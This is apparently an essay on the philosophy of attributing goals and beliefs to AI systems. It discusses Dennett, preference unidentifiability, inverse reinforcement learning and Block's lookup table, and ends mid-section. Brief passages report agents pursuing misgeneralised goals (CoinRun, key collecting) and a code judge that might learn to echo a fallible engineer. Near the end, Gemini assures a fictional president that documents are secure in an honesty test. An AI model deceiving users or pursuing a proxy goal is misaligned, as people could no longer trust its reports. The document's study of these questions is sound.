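Wrong goals and false beliefs can be hard to tell apart. In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed the keys it already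 had. The researchers say it had learned to collect as many keys as possible. But we could also say that it wanted to open chests, thought keys were still scarce, and mistook a picture of its keys for more of them.

With so many explanations available, someone can always find a way to keep attributing a goal. They can say that the lectern wants to return to its old place but can't because it has no legs. If we accept every explanation of this kind, no changed condition can count against any goal, and we return to the objection that everything has a goal. But rejecting all revisions would be too strict, since someone who misses a flight may have wanted to catch it but thought it was the next day.

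A reasonable rule is that after a failed prediction we may revise the goal, beliefs or abilities we attributed, but we must state the revised hypothesis before the conditions change again, and its next prediction must be correct. The failure that prompted the revision can't serve as this test, because we already used it to form the revised hypothesis.

We can apply this rule to the CoinRun agent. Suppose that after seeing it run past the coin, we decide that it wants the coin but believes the coin is always by the wall. We should then expect the agent to stop at the wall, or to turn back when it finds nothing on the other side. It does neither. We could add a belief that the coin is somewhere further on, but that revision would need its own test. The description "it goes as far right as it can" correctly predicted what the agent would do at the permeable wall without any revision.

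The rule isn't sufficient by itself. After our first push, someone might propose that the lectern wants to stay wherever people last put it. They can specify this desire before the second push, and it will correctly predict the result of that push and every later one. To reject the proposal, we again need the rival description that heavy objects stay where people leave them.

### Why success may not carry over

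A goal that has passed many such tests may still fail the next one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem about using the intentional stance to argue that AI could cause human extinction. Such arguments concern what a system would do in circumstances nobody has observed. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, Shah asks, why should we expect the predictions to stay reliable in those circumstances? He thinks the answer has to come from something else, such as how the system works inside, trends across many systems, or the kinds of solution its training tends to favour.

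One reply is to apply the intentional stance more strictly, and call something an agent only if the goal we attribute to it also lets us predict its behaviour correctly in new conditions. This sets a higher standard for agency, but doesn't give us a reason to think that any particular system meets it. Shah is right that we need further assumptions about what produces the behaviour. The difficulty is greater for language models, because people use them in far more varied situations than a maze, and no set of tests can distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions in every test.

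Varied tests give better evidence of a goal than repeated ones. If we have seen a commuter get home by train, by bus and, during a strike, on foot, we can be more confident that they will get past a closed road than if we have watched them take the same train a hundred times. But we draw that conclusion partly because we know people can plan a new route. We would be less confident about a program whose designers might have given it a separate rule for each of those three journeys.

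Knowing how a system came to behave as it does also helps us choose the next test. The CoinRun agent was trained on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. Anyone who knew this would have moved the coin first, while someone who had only watched the agent finish its levels might have changed the colour of the sky, the number of enemies or the height of the walls, and never thought of moving the coin.

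## When several goals predict equally well

A warehouse robot sets off down a corridor that leads to both the loading bay and the canteen. Until the corridor forks, its moves fit either destination, but we can already be confident that it is going somewhere. Naming one of the warehouse's 1,000 destinations takes 10 bits, but if two predict the moves equally well, naming the pair takes only 9. The tie therefore slightly strengthens the case that the robot has a goal, even though we can't tell which.

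Whether a system has a goal is a separate question from which goal it has. How much the second question matters depends on why two accounts of the system's goals and beliefs predict equally well. They may disagree about particular cases but be right equally often. They may agree about everything the system would ever do. Or they may agree only in the conditions we have tried so far, as with the robot's two destinations.

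### Two interpretations of Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett brings back the gamblers Brown and Jones, who now bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, so they sometimes bet against each other. In one case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

If Brown is right, Jones can put his own mistake down to noise. Dennett thinks this is no more ad hoc than Brown's own appeal to noise when he wrongly predicts whether Ella will order the steak or the lobster. Each man may be right in about half of their disagreements, with no pattern that would help either improve his predictions. Dennett concludes that both accounts could then describe real patterns, and that there need be no deeper fact about Ella that makes one of them the true account of her beliefs.

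Suppose both men answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do, and each gets 900 right. They disagree on 100 questions, and each is right on 50 of those, so they are both right on 850 and both wrong on 50. Given either man's predictions, it takes about 469 bits to record what Ella did. Someone who consults both men and knows these figures needs only about 379 bits, because the men are right 94% of the time when they agree and each is right half the time when they disagree. Anyone who just wants to predict Ella should therefore use both accounts, although we can't tell from the combined forecast what she wants.

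It takes a lot of evidence to show that two records are equal. If Brown would win 60% of the disagreements in the long run, it would typically take about 150 disagreements for the evidence to favour this over an even split by 20 to 1. If one prediction in ten produces a disagreement, that means 1,500 predictions. Many apparent ties may be due to a lack of data, and Dennett accepts that many would break as new cases came in. He claims only that some might never break, and he gives no real example of a tie that has lasted.

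He also thinks some accounts of Ella are better than others. Someone might insist that she wasn't suicidal and thought the gun was unloaded, having mistaken the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Each such belief makes the account longer, and we would soon do better to drop the account.

Dennett takes the idea of such ties from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two manuals for translating a language could conflict without any fact to decide between them. Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, accepted this but found it harmless. He compared the two manuals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature, such as 32 and 0 degrees. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. He seems to be right about Ella, because no conversion could make the prediction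 that she will kill herself equivalent to the prediction that she won't.

Dennett describes a different kind of tie in a footnote, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. They would make the same bets, so even an unlimited series of bets couldn't settle their dispute.

### A chess player who may want to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases and mistakes. They suppose that an observer knows the agent's whole policy, and ask which planner and reward function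 produced it.

Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

Consider a chess player who plays well but tends to overlook threats from distant bishops. At least five descriptions fit:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses a move |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks a few moves ahead, but overlooks distant bishops |
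| To lose | Looks ahead in the same way, then picks the move that seems worst for losing |
| To make exactly the moves they do make | Picks the move they want most |
| To avoid making exactly those moves | Picks the move they want least |
| Nothing | Follows a rule that gives a move for every position |

All five goals predict the same move in every position against every opponent. We can't tell them apart by changing the conditions, as we could with the robot's destinations, because the policy already specifies what the player would do in any new conditions.

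Choosing the simplest description seems natural. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the player's moves takes 50,000 bits. In each of the five descriptions, applying the planner to the reward function gives those moves. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no description can be shorter than 49,900 bits.

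We can also turn the program for the moves into a description of a player who wants nothing, by adding a short instruction to follow the program whatever the reward. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the whole description takes 50,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible. The same reasoning applies to the player who wants to make exactly those moves and the one who wants to avoid them. We can change "wants to win" to "wants to lose" by inserting just two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner. Simplicity therefore gives us no good reason to choose the player who wants to win.

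This argument has to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the intended description is a single digit. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Counting running time doesn't help either, because the player who wants nothing needs no more computation than the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended description of a person is longer than the perverse ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. If our player misses the best move in 200 positions, labelling each miss as a mistake or a preference could take up to 200 bits that the moves don't contain. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims more generally that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour does.

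The conjecture is more plausible for people than for this player, whose misses all follow one rule about bishops. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The goal of winning is still just as useful for prediction. The shortest program that produces the player's moves may well work by searching for checkmate. If so, describing the player as wanting nothing involves the same search, without calling checkmate a goal. Someone who preferred that description would still have to work out which moves lead to checkmate to predict the next one.

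### Which planners to allow

Dennett's recipe starts by assuming that the player is rational, which excludes most of the table. Someone following it would never consider a player who reliably does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about what others want. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

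Armstrong gives an informal version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, and readers responded by proposing ways to limit the options. One reader suggested accepting a description only if the agent does much better than random at achieving the goal, the planner is quick to compute, and the reward function is simple.

These three tests work fairly well for our chess player. They rule out the goal of losing, because someone who wins most of their games does worse than random at it. They also rule out any goal that every outcome satisfies equally, because nobody can do better than random at it. The goal of making exactly the moves the player makes fails the simplicity test, like the robot's listing target. However, "the player wants to capture pieces" probably passes all three. The reader who proposed the tests noticed that they tend to pick out simple steps towards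 a goal instead of the goal itself.

Another reader described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich, and argued that this was enough to rule out a desire to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but a vast number of others remain. The hard part is knowing whether the assumptions always hold and when there are enough of them to single out the right goal. A further objection in the discussion is that human actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. Under the better-than-random rule, we might then conclude that people want that future.

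A few such limits may be enough for a game with known rules and a short list of plausible goals, but nobody has written down a set that would be enough for everything a person does.

Even if we assume that an agent is perfectly rational, we may not know its beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds the last two tens. That is one of the 990 hands he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may believe from his confidence that he has the tens and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is rational under either goal, even though the two goals are opposites.

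But the two goals would predict different actions under some other conditions. If Alice could see Bob's cards, she would call with one goal and fold with the other.

### What an experimenter can find out

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an experimenter can learn by choosing such conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They assume the agent acts optimally in every environment, including new ones, so the experimenter knows the planner and only has to find the reward function.

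In one example, an agent takes the shortest route to square x from anywhere in a grid. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when that doesn't make the route longer. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away, it values y, and we have learned something about how much.

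Amin and Singh prove a much stronger result for an experimenter who can choose where each action leads from each state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so it takes seven rounds to find the best of 100 states and another seven to find the worst.

The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the agent takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 60%, but not when it is 50%. The value of that state then lies between 50% and 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Each further gamble halves this range, so ten rounds are enough to find the value to within a thousandth. The experimenter can test all the states at once, which brings the total to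 about 24 experiments.

One of the two uncertainties that remain after any number of experiments is the choice of units. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales does fit this case, since we can convert either set of values into the other without changing any prediction. The units would matter only if we wanted to compare how strongly two agents want something.

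The other uncertainty is whether the agent values all states equally. Amin and Singh deal with this by not requiring their method to identify an indifferent agent. We can also set indifference aside by comparing predictions, as we did with the robot's indifferent target.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. They recommend choosing each new maze so that even the agent's least informative response would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible one.

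This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Amin and Singh have already assumed an optimal planner.

### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Even when we know an agent's goal, we may also fail to predict what it will do in new conditions, because we don't know what it believes about them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much this limits prediction. They assume the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar conditions and always chooses the action it expects to work best.

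Their example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments, A and B, work. The AI wants as many patients as possible to recover, and we want to know which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level.

In the familiar conditions, 40% of patients already have this blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A for half, which adds 20 percentage points to B's lead across the whole population. Nobody has seen the other 60% at this level, so the AI might believe that only B would work for them there, or that only A would. It could expect B to be anywhere from 40 points worse than A (20 − 60) to 80 points better (20 + 60).

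Bellot and colleagues give two complete models of how blood pressure affects recovery that both fit everything we have observed. In one, B works for 80% of patients on the second drug and A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. Dennett has us assume that the AI believes the relevant truths its experience has made available, but its experience doesn't include patients on the second drug.

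An agent is called weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. If more than two thirds of patients already had the right blood pressure, and the treatments worked equally well for them, B would lead whatever the AI believed about the other patients. Seeing the AI succeed in several environments also narrows the range.

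The range widens if we know less about the change. Suppose we move the AI to a hospital where 90% of patients have this blood pressure, but we don't know why. The paper's bounds for those patients allow B to be anywhere from 55 points worse than A to 100 points better, because whatever changed their blood pressure may also have changed how the treatments work. If we know only that something about blood pressure will be different, we can't rule out either treatment, no matter how much behaviour we have observed.

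Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the AI has learned its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. In the example with the second drug, B could then be anywhere from 64 points worse to 82 points better by that measure. If we know nothing about how the measure relates to recovery, the range is again from 100 points worse to 100 points better.

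These worst-case limits allow for every set of beliefs that fits the data, however strange or unlikely. A doctor who knows how similar drugs interact could reasonably make a narrower prediction, and Bellot and colleagues show that some assumptions about causes narrow the range. But the doctor's confidence would then rest partly on medical knowledge, not only on the AI's behaviour.

### Goals that earn the same reward

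Someone who trains a system can choose its reward but may still not know which goal it has learned. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in all the training conditions. For example, if the coin in the game CoinRun is always beside the wall during training, the training is ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

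Their own example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The system could learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both goals earn full reward in training, but they lead to different answers for code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method has no preference among systems that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's label. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. Real training methods may favour one goal over the other, for example because it is easier to learn. But anyone who wants a guarantee has to show that the method favours the right goal, or use evidence other than behaviour.

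The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict. A system must then copy those mistakes to earn full reward, so every system that earns it has learned to give the engineer's label. An observer could at least tell from such mistakes which goal the system had learned.

The developers could try to separate the two goals by planting bugs that the engineer wouldn't find and rewarding the system for labeling that code correctly. But the system might then learn to give whatever label the developers believe is right, which differs from giving the correct label only for bugs that nobody knows about.

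### When the choice of goal matters

Anyone who uses this system to look for subtle bugs needs to know which goal it has, because the two goals lead to different answers. In the chess example, by contrast, an opponent can describe the player as wanting to win or as wanting to lose, because both descriptions lead to the same prediction for every move. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about theories that always lead to the same predictions. One may seem more plausible from the start, but no evidence can change their relative probability, and we can predict equally well with either.

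Which goal the player has matters a great deal to someone who wants to help. A coach who thinks the player wants to win will teach them to watch for distant bishops, which would hinder a player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to helpers who make no assumptions about the person's rationality. Whatever such a helper does, the person might have a reward function for which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

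Armstrong gives an example in which we know an agent's complete program and still can't tell what it wants. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses another. We could say that the switch overrode what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wants, and each description would predict every press.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same problem about manipulative advertising. If people buy a product after seeing an advert, they may have wanted it, or the advert may have led them to act against their preferences. A company that only wants to forecast its sales can use either explanation. A regulator deciding whether the advert harmed the company's customers has to choose between them, and can't do so by checking which better predicts what people buy.

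## Whether predictive success shows that the goal is in the system

Suppose the goal of winning predicts a chess computer's moves better than any rival description we know, even in unfamiliar positions, and no other goal predicts them as well. Attributing that goal to the computer is then useful to anyone who plays against it. But does the computer have the goal, or could we look inside and find that it doesn't?

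### Five explanations of the same success

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares five philosophers' views on a similar question about people. He thinks all five accept that ascribing beliefs and desires is a very reliable way to predict what people do, but they disagree about why it works.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor sets the strictest requirement for beliefs to be real. He holds that the brain must contain structures that match them, written in a "language of thought". On his view, we see the effects of an orderly hidden process, blurred by slips and errors of observation. Dennett compares this to his bar-code frames, because anyone who looked at the program that printed them would find perfect bars and a later step that adds the noise.

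Davidson, who compared rival translations to temperature scales, looks for the pattern in what people say and do. On this view, ascribing a belief to someone indirectly measures how their brain and body dispose them to behave. Dennett agrees, but he calls his own realism mild because he thinks two conflicting accounts of the same person, such as those given of Ella, could be equally good.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett supposes that Rorty would attribute the apparent success to people encouraging one another's interpretations. Dennett replies that we often explain success by accuracy. For example, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the hazards are. Bets are a stronger reply, because two people who bet that a car will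 arrive within the hour lose their money if it doesn't, even though they agreed that it would.

The philosopher Paul Churchland admires the predictive power of beliefs and desires, but expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that scientists will stop using these concepts. Dennett calls this a hunch. A description of every neuron would predict more, but it would take far too long to use.

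Churchland expects someone to find a better rival description, so the predictive test could prove him right. But no amount of success at predicting behaviour from outside would satisfy Fodor's demand.

### Bars that nobody told the program to print

Dennett answers Fodor with a second set of dot frames. He started with black dots that were densest around five vertical lines and thinned out gradually on either side, so the first frame had no sharp edges. A second program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, and gave all three the colour that most of them had.

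In a column where 70% of the dots are black, three dots picked at random have a black majority about 78% of the time. If we ignore how neighbouring votes affect one another, a second round of voting raises the figure to 88% and a third to 96%. A column that starts at 30% black falls to 4% after three rounds. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, much like those in the first set, although there is no instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white.

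Dennett and Churchland think language makes beliefs and desires more precise in a similar way. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a waiter asking "How many?" when a diner orders baked beans. Any number the diner gives will sound like a precise desire, though the diner had no such desire before the question.

We can also use a goal to predict behaviour when no part of the system explicitly represents it. In an earlier essay, Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". An opponent could have used this to predict the program's play, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. In *Real Patterns* he adds that evolution and learning tend to produce regularities of this kind. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them.

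The frames are good evidence that predictive success doesn't require a matching structure inside the system. But it can matter which process produced the pattern. Dennett notes that the first program puts its edges almost exactly at every tenth dot, while the second often puts them a dot to one side. Someone who only wants to send the picture can ignore this difference, but someone who wants wider bars can't, because only the first program has a number for the width.

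Dennett holds that beliefs have effects, though some readers took him to deny it. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. We can predict the crowd better from what people take the sign to mean than from the colour of its lettering. He concludes that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power. That doesn't follow if the pattern is only a correlation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The sign is better evidence of a causal power because we can change its meaning and count the customers.

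### A machine with a stored reply to everything

Fodor looks inside the system for structures that match beliefs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks instead whether a system could behave exactly as an intelligent being would, yet process information in a way that shows it isn't intelligent.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

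Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, but he holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He uses the example to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He also extends the example to behaviour in general. If a being's senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to each possible sequence of inputs.

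The tests we have discussed so far wouldn't exclude such a machine. Changing the conditions doesn't rule it out, because the table already has an entry for the new conditions. Comparing the goal with the rival description doesn't rule it out either, because the rival is the table, which is vastly longer than "she wants a cup of tea and thinks her nephew is a fool". By Dennett's definition in *True Believers*, the machine is a believer in the full sense.

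The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave a related example in *Sense and Content* (1983). A computer on Mars controls a human-looking body by radio, using a huge but finite list of what a typical person with a given history would do in given circumstances. The body behaves just as a person would. Peacocke uses the example to argue against the view that anything we can interpret as a rational agent from its behaviour must have beliefs and desires. The example also raises a question about location, since whatever chooses the body's movements isn't in the body.

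### Is it enough that the table can't exist?

An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's fifty sentences, but it is still about 10⁷⁵⁰.

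Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone claims that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable exception refutes the claim, just as a conceivable married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor".

Dennett makes two claims, and Block's example counts against only the first. The first is a definition, that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. The second is that we can infer a good deal about what is inside a system from our success in predicting it. Dennett argues that when engineers add ten percent more inputs or words to a system, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain copes with an enormous range of situations in a small space, so it must represent them in some compact and general way. This argument is about real systems, and Block's table could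 not be built, which supports it.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the more cautious view that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good evidence of real agency. This view is compatible with Block's example, because evidence can be good even if it would mislead us in cases that never arise. But anyone who holds it concedes his point of principle. Block says that researchers also concede it when they try to exclude his machine by requiring that an intelligent system avoid an exponentially growing search, because this adds a condition on internal processing, which is what he was arguing for.

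Block also describes a machine that meets their condition. It calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the result to control a robot that behaves as you would. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but the example is much less convincing than the table, because the simulation tracks every step your brain goes through, while the table only contains the results of other people's thinking.

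Smaller tables exist for chess, where programmers have calculated the outcome of best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, about 400 trillion in all. A computer with these tables can play the endings perfectly by looking up where each move leads. Its opponent can predict its moves from the goal of checkmate, just as if the computer were searching many moves ahead. The programmers did the search earlier, working backwards from checkmate to fill in the tables. So even in practice, predictive success doesn't prove that a system is searching for a way to its goal while it acts.

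### Whose goal is it?

Another reply is that the goal is real but belongs to whoever wrote the table or holds the controls. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one version, that software can't have goals because they belong solely to the human operator, as an old reflex.

Block gives an example where this kind of reply is clearly right. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Each opponent can predict Jones's moves by assuming he wants to win. But someone who can see both boards can predict Jones's moves exactly from the rule that he copies, and needs to assume a goal of winning only to predict the grandmasters' moves. If one grandmaster leaves, Jones has no moves to copy and doesn't know what to play against the other.

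We can test Peacocke's body in the same way. If we jam its radio link, the body stops behaving like a person, so we should look for the goals on Mars. But there we find a computer working through a list, and we face the same question as with Block's machine.

The reply works less well for that machine, because the goals that predict its answers needn't be its programmers'. Block says that all the intelligence it shows is theirs, and that one of them must have thought of any clever pun it produces. But when the machine outputs a request for tea, the programmers may not want any tea. They wanted to write down what Aunt Bertha would say. The judge's questions also never reach them, whereas someone at the other end of a two-way radio has to hear a question to answer it. Block adds that a table like this could logically come into existence without programmers, and then there would be nobody else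 to have the goal.

False beliefs are also hard to assign to anyone but the system. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The operator doesn't believe the customer lives on the highway, so to predict where the pizza will land, we have to attribute that false belief to the drone.

So neither reply answers the objection of principle. We can accept that Block's machine has goals if we mean only that ascribing them gives predictive leverage. If we mean more, we have to say what else a system needs in order to have goals, and then check whether the machine has it by looking inside.

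One sign that a goal is in the system is a part that affects behaviour in many situations. Changing one entry in Block's table changes the machine's reply at only one point in a conversation. But if a chess program scores positions by a single rule and searches for the best one, reversing that rule will change its moves in nearly every position. The goal of winning then corresponds to a part of the program that we can find and alter.

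### A Go network that doesn't look ahead

Many real systems fall between a table and a program that searches. AlphaGo's policy network, the earlier example from *Agents and Devices*, converts a position directly into a probability for each move. Used alone, it does not search through the opponent's possible replies.

The Go network can't store a move for every position, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and the network has only millions of weights. Since it plays well in positions that never came up in training, its weights must capture something general about which moves help a player win. In this case, we learn something about the network's insides when we successfully predict its moves from the goal of winning, but we don't learn whether any part of it represents winning or whether it compares possible futures.

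*Can AI systems have free will?* points out that even if an algorithm only minimises a measure of error, some internal states might come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product. Whether they do depends on the particular system, so we can't tell just from the algorithm.

If we reversed the rules of Go, the network would keep playing the old game until someone retrained it, like the chess computer with the old rules built in. We could give a program that searches the new goal by changing its scoring rule, and it could then play reasonably well. If an optimizer has to compare outcomes while it acts, the network isn't one, although the training that produced it was optimization.

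### Beliefs that fit what the system does

We can return to the consistency test in Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* as an alternative to looking for a part that represents the goal. An observer assigns a belief to each internal state. Whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The system's output must also be the best action for an agent with that belief and the goal the observer chose.

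In one of their examples, the internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 2 if m is at least 0.1188, and 1 otherwise. Suppose m is 0.5, so the output is 2, and the machine then receives input 1. Its mechanical rule for this case gives the new state:

9/5 − 72/(5m + 60) = 0.648

We can interpret m as the machine's estimate of the probability that some hidden condition holds. In the decision problem that Biehl and Virgo use, a machine that starts at 0.5 and outputs 2 should expect the condition to hold next with probability 0.45. Input 1 then arrives 90% of the time if the condition holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

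(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The two numbers agree, as they do for every other state and input. The researchers built the machine from a solution that Edward Sondik published in 1978, so its outputs are also the best ones for these beliefs.

This test uses the system's internal workings, but it doesn't require the hidden condition to exist outside the mathematics. A system passes even if all its beliefs are false, as long as it updates them correctly. The updating must be exactly Bayesian, though, so a person who reasons well but only approximately would fail.

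Having a consistent set of beliefs may require very little of a system. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, but researchers have since built simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. They define a belief as a set of possibilities, without probabilities.

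Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees or below and off at 20 or above. The room warms by a degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by a degree a minute when it is off. Once the room is at 19 with the heating on, it keeps alternating between 19 and 20. We can say that when the heating is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20. These beliefs are always correct, and they change when the temperature does.

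The theorem also covers a doorstop, which succeeds at holding a door open just by being there. It has only one state, so we have to assign it one belief that never changes, roughly that all is well and will remain so. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. The difference seems to be how strongly a system's states and surroundings influence each other, but the researchers don't yet offer a way to measure this.

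McGregor and colleagues use only outward behaviour, and in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* they treat a mechanism and a goal as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour rather than competing hypotheses. They also show that the beliefs that make an action rational can differ from those the evidence supports.

Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Nine times in ten it succeeds at the first step and enters room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing button A would bring a second success in X, while pressing B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should press B, because if it is in X it has already met its goal. So it acts as if it were certain of being in Y, although it is probably in X. Ascribing the belief that it is in Y predicts the action perfectly, but we might not find that belief if we looked inside the agent.

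Consistency alone can't exclude Block's machine either. If it stores a single reply to each remark, its policy is deterministic, so some combination of goal and beliefs makes that policy uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, the study of how to act well with limited memory or computing power, might explain why the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, which their framework can't yet explain.

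The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), supplies the proofs and begins to develop this idea, but doesn't fill the gap. It also questions whether we can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. One of its examples comes from a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never does misses both. If the driver turns off with probability q at each exit, the chance of success is q(1 − q), which is greatest when q is one half.

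Tossing a coin at each exit therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other strategy without memory does as well. A driver with a memory would succeed every time by passing the first exit and taking the second. Whether tossing a coin is the best way to pursue the goal depends on how much the driver can remember, which is a fact about what is inside the driver.

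## What the test shows about language models

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a large body of writing, then train further to answer like a helpful assistant. Users routinely explain a model's behavior by what it thinks or wants, but these explanations are hard to check.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us work out the third. Most animals feed, flee, fight and mate, so we can usually guess what an animal wants and then infer what it believes from what it does. We are unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. In a conversation its only actions are more text, so we can't catch it doing one thing while saying another.

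A language model may also be playing a role. The prompt in one honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that every document was secure, which looks like an attempt to deceive. But its reply began "I snap to attention" and described the agent's posture and steady gaze, so Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was treating the prompt as an exercise in fiction. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

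Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then kept calling itself Qwen under ordinary questioning, though strong contrary evidence could change its answer. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. The two prompts look alike, and only follow-up questions show whether the model is playing a role or believes what it says.

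### The character, the model and the written goal

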